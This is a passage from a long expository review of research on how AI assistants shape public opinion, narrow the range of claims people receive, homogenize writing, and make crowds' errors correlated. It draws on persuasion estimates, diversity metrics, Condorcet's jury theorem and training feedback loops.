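The estimate assumes that each of the 13% has one full conversation about the same issue, with an assistant that argues for the same side. But people ask about many different things, and most assistants aren't instructed to argue for a side. If rival campaigns ran persuasive assistants of equal strength and reach, their effects on average opinion could cancel out. The 10.6-point shift was also measured in paid participants. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that far fewer people may be willing to talk politics with a persuasive chatbot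 for several minutes than to watch a 30-second advertisement. The effect is also smaller if the conversation replaces an advertisement or a canvasser's visit that would have persuaded some of the same people. Persuasion continues to fade after the first month, and 14% of the initial effect remained after five to ten months, which reduces the average shift to 0.19 points.

There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. More people use chatbots now than in 2024. An assistant built for maximum persuasion, with an effect of 15.9 points, would raise the result from 0.55 to 0.83 points. People might also have many of these conversations, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects would build up. The calculation treats the other 87% of voters as unaffected, but some of them will hear the arguments from people who used the assistant.

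Covert persuasion could reach everyone who uses a chatbot, not just those who ask about politics. About 41% of eligible voters in the same survey used one. Velez and colleagues found a covert effect equivalent to 1.25 points on a 100-point scale. If all of these users shifted by that much, the average across eligible voters would move about 0.5 points. This is close to the first estimate but probably too high for ordinary use, because the experiment paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and steered them towards economic subjects. Either shift would be hard to notice but could matter in a close election.

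### Opinion change and truth

Neither estimate shows whether the population has become better informed. Suppose two assistants each raise a town's support for a bypass by 10 points, one by accurately describing the cost and likely effect on traffic, and the other by understating the cost by half. Their persuasive effects are identical, but the first increases the number of people who know what the road will cost, while the second reduces it. To detect this difference, researchers would have to ask people what they think the bypass will cost as well as whether they support it.

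They would also need to know what people would have heard otherwise. Tappin argues that a chatbot that changes votes through accurate evidence and reasonable arguments is not obviously harmful, and that much ordinary political advertising is selective or misleading. A persuasive assistant that is wrong in 19% of its claims could therefore leave voters better or worse informed, depending on how accurate the source it replaced was. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

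When a claim is simply true or false, the Brier score can measure the gain or loss in accuracy. Someone who is 50% sure of a false conspiracy theory scores 0.25. An average conversation with the standard GPT-4o improves that score to 0.14 if the model argues against the theory, and worsens it to 0.38 if the model argues for it. If half of a population has each kind of conversation, the average belief hardly changes, and the average score worsens slightly, to 0.26.

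## How wide a range of claims people receive

Suppose a thousand people ask an assistant about the Berlin Wall. Every answer might be true and free of persuasion, yet all thousand people might learn the same ten facts. Accuracy tests wouldn't detect this, because they score each answer separately. To measure variety, researchers have to collect many answers on the same topic and count the distinct claims in them.

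In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this for 27 language models and 155 topics, including nuclear weapons and K-pop. Most of the topics were public figures and historical events from 12 countries.

### From answers to an effective number of claims

Wright and colleagues gave each model 200 differently worded requests on each topic, such as a request for an essay about democracy. The models produced 1.7 million answers, which another language model split into 70 million single claims.

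They then grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Two claims match if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" matches "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall fell". It doesn't match "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989", which adds the month.

A more common method is to turn each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and measure how closely two lists match. The result, *cosine similarity*, is 1 for identical texts and usually near 0 for unrelated ones. But two texts can score high and still contradict each other. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" scores 0.94 against the same sentence with "not" added.

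The last step turns the groups into a single score. Simply counting them would give a claim that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared in every answer. Wright and colleagues instead used *Hill-Shannon diversity*, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The part inside the brackets is the entropy, and D is the effective number of equally common claims. If four claims each have a 25% share, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386, and D is 4. If one claim has an 85% share and three others have 5% each, the entropy is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150 = 0.588, and D is only about 1.8 because a reader would mostly meet one of the four claims.

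The score also depends on sample size. A few hundred claims might include nearly everything in a repetitive model's output on a topic, but miss much of what a more varied source contains. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's *coverage*, the chance that one more claim would belong to a group already in the sample. Coverage is roughly 1 minus the share of claims that appear only once, so if 100 out of 1,000 claims appear only once, it is about 90%. For each topic, they randomly discarded claims from the better-covered samples until every model's coverage matched the lowest.

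### More varied than before, but less than the web

Variety rose between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, all except Qwen. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored more than five times as high as the GPT-4o version released a year earlier. This counts against the view that models' answers are stuck in a narrow range or getting narrower.

For comparison, Wright and colleagues put the first 40 Google results for each topic through the same steps. The web pages averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The web pages were therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and further ahead of every other model. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the gap measured that way is 15.7%.)

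*Retrieval*, which lets a model consult web pages before it answers, narrowed the gap. Models relying on their training averaged about 940 effective claims, and retrieval added about 660. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied. The searches used Google's US region, and American topics were among those that gained most. Retrieval helps only as long as web pages remain varied, which they might not if AI writes more of them.

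Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same material more often. OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of its models, so this finding comes from models with at most 72 billion parameters.

To see whose knowledge the models reproduced, the researchers also matched the models' claims on topics from eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The English articles were significantly better represented for five countries, and the other three showed no significant difference. All the requests were in English, however, so someone asking about Brazil in Portuguese might receive a different mix.

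### How much the gap means

The grouping of claims is imperfect. A language model that checked samples of the groups gave them 4.17 out of 5 for whether their claims shared information. It also judged that about 14% of the leftover claims it examined belonged in an existing group. Missed matches like these make every source look more varied than it is. They would bias the comparison only if they were more common for some sources than for others, which is quite possible. Forty web pages have many authors, who word the same fact in different ways, so the software may miss more matches among their claims. This could explain part of the web's lead over GPT-5, though probably not its much larger lead over most of the other models.

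The choice of 40 web pages also affects the comparison. Wright and colleagues call it a weak baseline, because they searched only for the topic's name and sampled a smaller share of what the web contains than of what the models can say. By that reasoning, the true gap is larger. But the comparison weights the first and fortieth results equally, and few people read as far as the fortieth. If most searchers open the same two or three pages, they may receive a narrower range of claims than people who put 200 different requests to GPT-5.

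The score also does not depend on whether the claims are true. False claims, such as a wrong date on a web page or a biography invented by a model, add to the measured diversity of their source. Some of the small models' advantage may come from such errors. Wright and colleagues accept that researchers should consider diversity alongside factual accuracy, but they did not measure the two together.

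### What appears by default and what appears on request

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by counting only valid answers. They start with a list of acceptable answers to a question and measure the portion that a model produces. They call this portion *coverage*, a term Wright and colleagues use in a different sense.

In one test, ten models were each asked to write about a well-known physicist 100 times in each of several formats, such as a short biography or a poem. Together they named 70 of the 1,077 people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, or about 6%. Einstein was the most frequent choice overall, but when asked for a short article, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times.

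In another test, the models had to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid's proof multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds one, which gives a number with a prime factor that isn't on the list, so no finite list is complete. Mathematicians have published at least 200 other proofs or variants, but in ten attempts leading models gave only Euclid's. His proof is correct and probably the best one to learn first, but a student who never sees another misses techniques that might help with other problems.

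Models can often produce more variety than they show. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish *accessible* diversity, which appears in response to ordinary requests, from *latent* diversity, which appears when someone keeps asking for an answer that isn't on a growing list of exclusions. They tested this with six professions, including poets and women philosophers:

| How the user asked | Different valid names in ten answers, on average |
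|---|---|
| The same request in ten separate conversations | 2.9 |
| Each new request listed the names to avoid | 7.8 |
| One conversation, asking each time for a different person | 8.2 |

Asking for someone else therefore recovered most of the variety that ten answers could contain. Making the output more random did little, because the wording changed but the model still named the same person. Models differed widely in longer searches. After 100 rounds with exclusions, Gemini 3 had produced 88 valid names on average and Qwen 2.5 only 26. About 71% of Qwen 2.5's names were invalid, and it once quoted Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

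Users have to know that alternatives exist before they ask for them. Someone who receives an essay about Einstein has no reason to think anything is missing, since only a person who sees many users' answers, such as a teacher marking thirty essays, would notice the repetition. People receive a wider range of answers if they use different assistants. When asked to prove Fermat's little theorem, for example, Google's Gemini models used induction, while OpenAI's models tended to use Euler's theorem.

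The 6% figure for physicists probably exaggerates the problem. Kirsten and colleagues point out that Wikipedia's lists are incomplete, which would make the true coverage even lower. But the models were supposed to choose someone well known, and probably not all 1,077 people on the list are. The study also had no human comparison, and if 100 people each had to name a physicist, many would say Einstein too.

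### Comparing models with people

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues took a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also passed that threshold, because they addressed the same request in a similar style. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the models' answers do converge somewhat, but less than the original comparison suggested.

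Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 85% of the answers that offered a single metaphor compared time to a river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, close to the score in the earlier 85% example. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

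*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compares metaphors written by 644 people and by three models for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class. The models wrote in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. At ordinary settings, every model's metaphors were more alike than those of any group of people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, reaching 75% of the variety of people writing without AI. Increasing the randomness setting made the models' metaphors more varied, but at the highest setting about one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish. This is good evidence that models write a narrower range of short metaphors than people do, though it may not apply to factual questions.

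### What happens to people's own ideas

The first experiments suggested that an assistant's narrowness carries over into people's work even when they use it only as a starting point. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged their stories more creative and more enjoyable, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that year that people brainstorming with ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) attributes the similarity to the model suggesting similar ideas to different users.

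Later experiments compare different kinds of help. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, some participants received five suggested metaphors from GPT-4o. Others wrote their own metaphor and received help only with explaining it. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write short essays alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles, such as finding counterarguments and checking the logic. They then extracted and compared the essays' key points.

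| Experiment | Help from AI | Similarity without AI | Similarity with AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and Yakura (native English speakers) | Suggested metaphors | 0.421 | 0.457 | Yes |
| Dong and Yakura (native English speakers) | Help explaining the writer's own metaphor | 0.421 | 0.426 | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | One assistant | 0.735 | 0.748 | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | Two assistants with different roles | 0.735 | 0.737 | No |

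The two experiments measured similarity differently, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.56 for similarity when playing the participants in Dong and Yakura's study, so the suggested metaphors moved native speakers about a quarter of the way from their score when writing alone to the model's score. A single assistant had a small effect on essays. The result for two assistants is uncertain because the difference between one and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065).

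Without AI, people whose first language wasn't English wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers (0.398 against 0.421, where lower scores mean more variety). When AI suggested metaphors, the two groups scored almost the same, at 0.451 and 0.457. The AI may have removed some of the variety that different languages bring, but a direct test of whether it narrowed the gap was not significant.

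Writers have good reason to accept AI suggestions, which raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by almost 5 points out of 100 in Dong and Yakura's experiment. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI but writers together produce a narrower range of stories.

People can change what an assistant gives them, however. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), people used an assistant freely while writing a short story (200 participants) or an advertisement for a camera (400 participants). The assistant's first full drafts were, on average, 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted. Participants had removed much of the similarity by editing and asking for changes. Even so, their texts were significantly more alike than texts written without AI on 19 of 28 embedding-based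 tests.

Half of the participants could win a bonus for originality, and the rest for technical quality. Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the camera advertisements more varied on six of seven measures, though still less varied than those written without AI. It made no significant difference to the stories, which had a smaller sample. People who kept little of the assistant's text generally wrote stories as varied as those written without AI, but they had chosen how much to keep, so they may have been more original writers anyway. Participants with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, so there is little reason to expect its effect on variety to fade as people get used to these tools.

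### Style, claims and beliefs

Texts can become more alike in style without becoming more alike in content. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, AI help with explanations left the metaphors about as varied as before, but the metaphors and explanations taken together were significantly more similar than those written without AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a similar result from Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which AI made the writing more uniform but kept the core content.

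The opposite happened in Jo and Raghavan's story experiment. Writers with AI used wording about as varied as that of writers without it, but their stories were still more alike on the embedding tests. Counting only shared words and phrases would have missed this similarity.

Neither result shows that people's beliefs have become more alike. Someone can submit an essay containing an assistant's argument without being convinced by it, or read ten varied claims and believe only the one they already agreed with. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that AI can steer writers towards viewpoints the model favours, which is closer to an effect on belief. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) warns that widespread use of the same models could standardise reasoning as well as language. The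 writing experiments support part of that concern, but they measured what people wrote in sessions lasting minutes. To find out whether a population's beliefs are converging, researchers would have to ask people what they think some time later, when they are not using the assistant.

### When less variety is an improvement

Convergence is good when it comes from people giving up false beliefs. Suppose 60 of 100 people know that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, 20 blame the Earth's distance from the Sun, and 20 think the Sun itself grows hotter and cooler. Their Hill-Shannon diversity is 2.6. After using an assistant, 90 people give the right explanation and 5 hold each false one. Diversity has fallen to 1.5, and the group is better informed.

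A measure restricted to valid answers would not count this as a loss, because there is one correct explanation before and after, so the score would stay at 1. The measure would still register a loss of useful variety. Suppose a town is debating a bypass, and residents' letters to the council are equally likely to raise its cost, its effect on traffic, the noise or the damage to wildlife. If residents start drafting their letters with the same assistant and 85% of their points are about traffic, diversity falls from 4 to 1.8, although every letter may be accurate. Councillors who rely on the letters would hear much less about the other three concerns.

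Someone has to decide which answers are valid. This is easy for questions about the seasons and fairly easy for mathematical proofs, but much harder for political questions, where an unpopular claim may later turn out to be right. The case for keeping minority views in circulation is stronger on unsettled questions, especially if people will later pool their judgments. Many everyday questions also have several valid answers. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to classify 500 short questions that people had asked ChatGPT, and it put about 75% in this category. For many of these, such as a request for a dinner recipe, the user wants only one good answer.

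## Why shared errors can make a better-informed crowd less reliable

Electorates, juries and committees pool their members' judgments. An assistant can make every member of such a group better informed and still make the group's verdict worse. The members' average score would then rise while the score of their combined view fell, so Dunn's two ways of scoring a group would give opposite results.

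This is one of several effects that AI could have on groups. Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) survey the benefits and risks in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*. According to the Max Planck Society's summary of the article, *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, AI could help more people take part in discussions through translation and writing assistance, but it could also create a false sense of agreement if its replies leave out minority views.

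### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published his *jury theorem* in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, meaning one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

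If 101 independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and the number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

Now suppose they all copy an assistant that is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. But they all vote the same way, so the majority is also right only 90% of the time, and the group's rate of wrong verdicts rises from 2% to 10%.

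A minority of copiers can do most of this damage. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, model a group whose members first form their own opinions and then see an AI's answer. Each member copies it with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps their own opinion. With the same 101 people and the same assistant, this gives:

| Chance that each person copies | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of the majority |
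|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 61.5% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 63% | 97.7% |
| 20% | 66% | 93.4% |
| 30% | 69% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

A little copying helps slightly, because the assistant is usually right and the other members can still outvote it when it is wrong. Once the chance of copying reaches 30%, they usually can't. In a large group whose members are right with probability p when they don't copy, the majority will be right when the assistant is wrong only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). This limit is one in six when p is 60%, and three in eight when p is 80%.

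Real copying rates can exceed the lower of these limits. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged things such as skin lesions and deepfakes. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had first answered correctly switched to its answer about 20% of the time. At that rate, a large group can outvote a wrong assistant only if its members are right more than 62.5% of the time on their own.

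If everyone copies the assistant, the majority verdict improves only when the assistant is right more often than the majority would have been without it. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would help five independent people who are each right 60% of the time, since their majority is right only 68% of the time. Copying would stop helping at about 40 such people, whose majority would also be right about 90% of the time. If each of the 101 people were right only 45% of the time, their majority would be right about 16% of the time, since Condorcet's theorem implies that larger groups do worse when each member is right less than half the time. Copying the assistant would raise that to 90%.

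### When errors cancel out

Groups also pool numbers, for example by averaging several people's estimates of what a bypass will cost. The error of the average follows an exact rule:

crowd squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean. The rule follows from splitting each person's error into two parts, the distance from their estimate to the group's mean and the distance from that mean to the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged, the product of the two parts averages to zero, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. The rule therefore holds whether or not people are independent.

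Suppose the true value is 100 and four people estimate it with and without an assistant:

| | Estimates | Average individual squared error | Variance | Crowd squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 80, 90, 110, 120 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| With the assistant | 94, 95, 95, 96 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 25 |

The people using the assistant are much more accurate as individuals, but they all guess too low, so averaging doesn't help them. Advice improves a crowd's estimate only if it reduces the average individual error by more than it reduces the variance. Here it reduces the average individual error by 224.5 and the variance by 249.5, so the crowd's error grows by 25.

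The same rule applies to probabilities, with the Brier score as the squared error. It may also apply to the experiment in which a chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot improved individual accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with a right answer. This helps people who decide alone, but a group that averaged its members' answers could still have become less accurate if their estimates had become similar enough.

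Greater variance does not always reduce the crowd's error. Estimates of 60, 80, 100 and 120 have twice the variance of the first set in the table, but their crowd error is 100. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) makes a related distinction, for groups of AI models, between weakly correlated errors and mere spread among the estimates. Adding random noise to an assistant's answers would increase the spread, but it would also make each user less accurate.

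### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

*Error correlation* is the degree to which people, or models, are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If n people have an average error correlation of r, their effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 1,000 people count as about 10 independent people, and so do a million, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

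The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing 20 people from one street reveals less about a city than interviewing 20 from different streets. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the calculation behind it for voters who are each right with probability p. The variance of the share who are right is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

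The variance in the share of voters who are right shrinks towards zero as the group grows, provided the voters are independent. If they are correlated, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)r, where p is each voter's chance of being right and r is the correlation between any two voters, so there is always some risk that most of the group will be wrong together.

The effective number can make a crowd look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out any error that everyone makes by the same amount on every question. If all 1,000 people overestimate every road's cost by £5 million, their average will also be £5 million too high.

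### Different assistants, similar mistakes

Using several assistants protects a crowd less when their errors are correlated, as they often are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. People have good reason to choose the most accurate models, so their choices can make shared errors more likely.

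Random choice is a low baseline, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. But shared errors cause practical problems whatever their source. For example, Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

Newer results support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap comes from giving weaker models a vote, and someone who didn't know which model was best wouldn't have known to choose it. On 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so the vote missed an available right answer about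 14% of the time.

Several studies convert such overlaps into an effective number of independent votes. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about shares. The models tended to be right or wrong together (a correlation of 0.96), so the three counted as 1.03 votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the models had been independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI graders counted as about 2.2 votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software packages counted as about 1.6.

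Not all of these numbers measure shared mistakes. The software study correlated the models' answers, including the correct ones, and accurate models would often agree even if their errors were unrelated.

The comparison with people in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has a similar problem. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro contrasts this correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. But the error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcome. If two people correctly gave a 70% chance to each of many events, their errors would be identical every time, although neither had made a mistake.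 Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects uncertainty that nobody could have removed, and the gap between models and people is hard to judge without testing both on the same questions.

People may give too much weight to agreement between models. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants advice from panels of AIs. Small panels improved people's accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger panels did not improve it further. When the panel largely agreed, people relied on it too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

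### An experiment with forecasters

Few experiments on AI advice report the accuracy of both the crowd and its individual members. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports both for 991 people who made six forecasts. One group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow the habits of very good forecasters. A second used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had an older model that gave no forecasts.

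The researchers treated each group's median forecast as the crowd's judgment. They also repeated the analysis without the third question, because its results differed sharply from the others. Lower scores are better:

| Assistant | Individual error, six questions | Crowd error, six questions | Individual error, without question 3 | Crowd error, without question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
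| Careful | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

When question 3 is excluded, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the crowd's error, as the theory predicts. Its forecasts were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%, so people who followed it tended to err in the same direction. The careful assistant reduced both individual and crowd error, probably because it was closer to the truth on every question.

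When all six questions are included, however, the overconfident assistant made the crowd most accurate. The averages imply that the crowd's error on question 3 was roughly 2.5 in the control group and 1.1 with the overconfident assistant. The control group probably guessed much too low. If so, an assistant that guessed too high would have pulled people towards the truth. A shared error can therefore help a crowd that already errs in the opposite direction.

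Schoenegger and colleagues planned to analyze all six questions and dropped question 3 only after seeing the data. They conclude that the results give no clear picture of how AI advice affects crowds. Their experiment shows that individuals can do better while the crowd does worse, but five or six questions are too few to show how often this happens.

Spiro looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but their movement towards the eventual outcomes explained this. The remaining effect of the models was small and could have been zero.

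That result is weak evidence that forecasters were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Its second set of forecasts began in February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. The study also compared those forecasts with predictions from newer models than the forecasters could have consulted.

### Crowds without AI

Condorcet's 101 independent people are an idealisation. Real people read the same newspapers, went to similar schools and find the same questions hard. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined how often three people were all wrong about the same item. This happened 39 times as often as independence would predict when people labelled images, and 2.7 times as often both when they identified emotions in clips and when they forecast world events.

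In the forecasting data, shared errors seem to come more from shared information than from a shared method. Forecasters with the same training had no more errors in common than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so this is only an association. An assistant that gives everyone the same facts would be more like sharing forecasts than sharing training.

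Even small correlations between people's errors can make a large crowd's majority much less accurate. In the model of correlated voters from *Unanimously Bullish*, an error correlation of less than 0.02 is enough to reduce the accuracy of the 101 people's majority from 98% to 90%. At 0.1, the bottom of the range Spiro cites for people, the majority is right only about 73% of the time, and adding more people would barely help. The assistant that is right 90% of the time would be much more accurate than that majority, so copying it would improve the group's verdict as well as each member's accuracy.

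Some existing crowds are much more accurate than this. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on Spiro's 568 questions, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. If every forecaster had copied that model, the crowd's squared error would have nearly doubled. But Metaculus attracts experienced forecasters, and newer models might do better than these three, so the result could easily be different for another crowd and assistant.

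Social influence can also make a crowd more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions, let them revise their answers after seeing what others had said, and found that even mild influence could undermine the advantage of averaging. Becker and colleagues (2017) replied with a theoretical model and an experiment in which influence made people's estimates more alike and the group's estimate more accurate. People in the experiment estimated quantities such as the calories in food (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*).

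Becker and colleagues found that the improvement depended on how evenly influence was spread. Groups became reliably more accurate in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. In centralised networks, where a few people dominate, the group's error was more likely to grow.

Influence can make a crowd more accurate when people with good estimates change them less than people with bad ones do. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 98, 70 and 60, for an average of 76. If the first person keeps their guess and the others move halfway to the average, the new guesses are 98, 73 and 68. Their average is about 80, which is closer to the truth, and their variance has fallen.

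An assistant that everyone consults would be like the dominant person in a centralised network, though the assistant may know far more than the average member, whereas a popular person may not. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the network's structure alone did not predict the result, because its effect depended on how people's initial estimates were distributed. This fits what happened on Schoenegger and colleagues' third question.

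Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, found that groups of language models also became less accurate when the less competent models had the most influence. People might respond differently.

### Agreeing too early

Voting and averaging combine opinions that people already have, but groups also have to find things out. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) treats collective problem-solving as a separate research field from the wisdom of crowds. In problem-solving, early agreement can stop a group from gathering the evidence that would correct its errors.

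The philosopher Kevin Zollman developed this argument in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his model, each scientist tests whichever of two methods they currently think is better. They share their results and update their beliefs. If an unlucky run of early results convinces everyone that the better method is worse, they all stop testing it and never discover their mistake.

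Suppose an old treatment is known to cure 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%, but nobody knows the new one's rate yet. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on ten patients. If they pool the 100 results at once, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 patients recover, in which case all ten doctors return to the old treatment for good. If each doctor instead relies on their own ten patients for a while, each has a 26% chance of giving up on the new treatment. The chance that all ten give up is less than one in 500,000, so at least one doctor almost certainly keeps testing it.

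Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by E. D. Palmer found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

The diversity needs to be temporary, because the doctors who give up on the new treatment would leave their patients worse off if they never learned from the others. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that limiting communication helps in Zollman's model only when the problem is hard, for example when the two methods are almost equally good. When one method is clearly better, scientists can share everything immediately with little risk.

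An assistant that gave all ten doctors the same summary of the evidence and the same recommendation would in effect pool their results at once. If its evidence included many more patients, the risk of a mistake would be small. If it had little evidence, it could protect the doctors by saying how uncertain it was, or by recommending the new treatment to some of them so that testing continued.

### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

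A group can use an assistant and still keep its members' judgments independent by collecting them before anyone sees the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested a version of this in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, with an overall advantage of 4.45 percentage points. It worked mainly because people underused good advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In the corresponding cases, the second person independently sided with the AI 71% of the time.

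When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Based on Berger and colleagues' averages, this advantage would disappear if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

Some of the improvement also came from extra work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. The researchers paired people's existing answers after the fact, and someone who knew they were settling a disagreement might judge differently.

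Combining people with AI can be worthwhile even when each AI adds little to the others. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, groups of language models soon stopped improving as they grew, while groups of people improved steadily. Mixed groups eventually did better than either. A hospital could have its doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. This would be much harder in an election, because many voters will have consulted an assistant weeks before the count.

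## What happens when AI learns from beliefs it has shaped

Developers regularly replace an assistant with a newer model, which learns partly from what people have written since the last one. Some of those people formed their views by asking the old model. Their beliefs go into articles and posts, then into the training data, and finally back to users as answers.

Suppose a chatbot overstates the cost of a road bypass, several residents repeat the figure online, and the next model learns it from their posts. Anyone who asks that model gets the same figure, and if they check it on the web, they find residents who agree. The posts look like independent estimates, even though they all repeat the first chatbot's answer.

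Software that detects AI-generated text wouldn't catch AI answers that people restate in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without its help. A person wrote every word, but the substance still came from ChatGPT. Writers who rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

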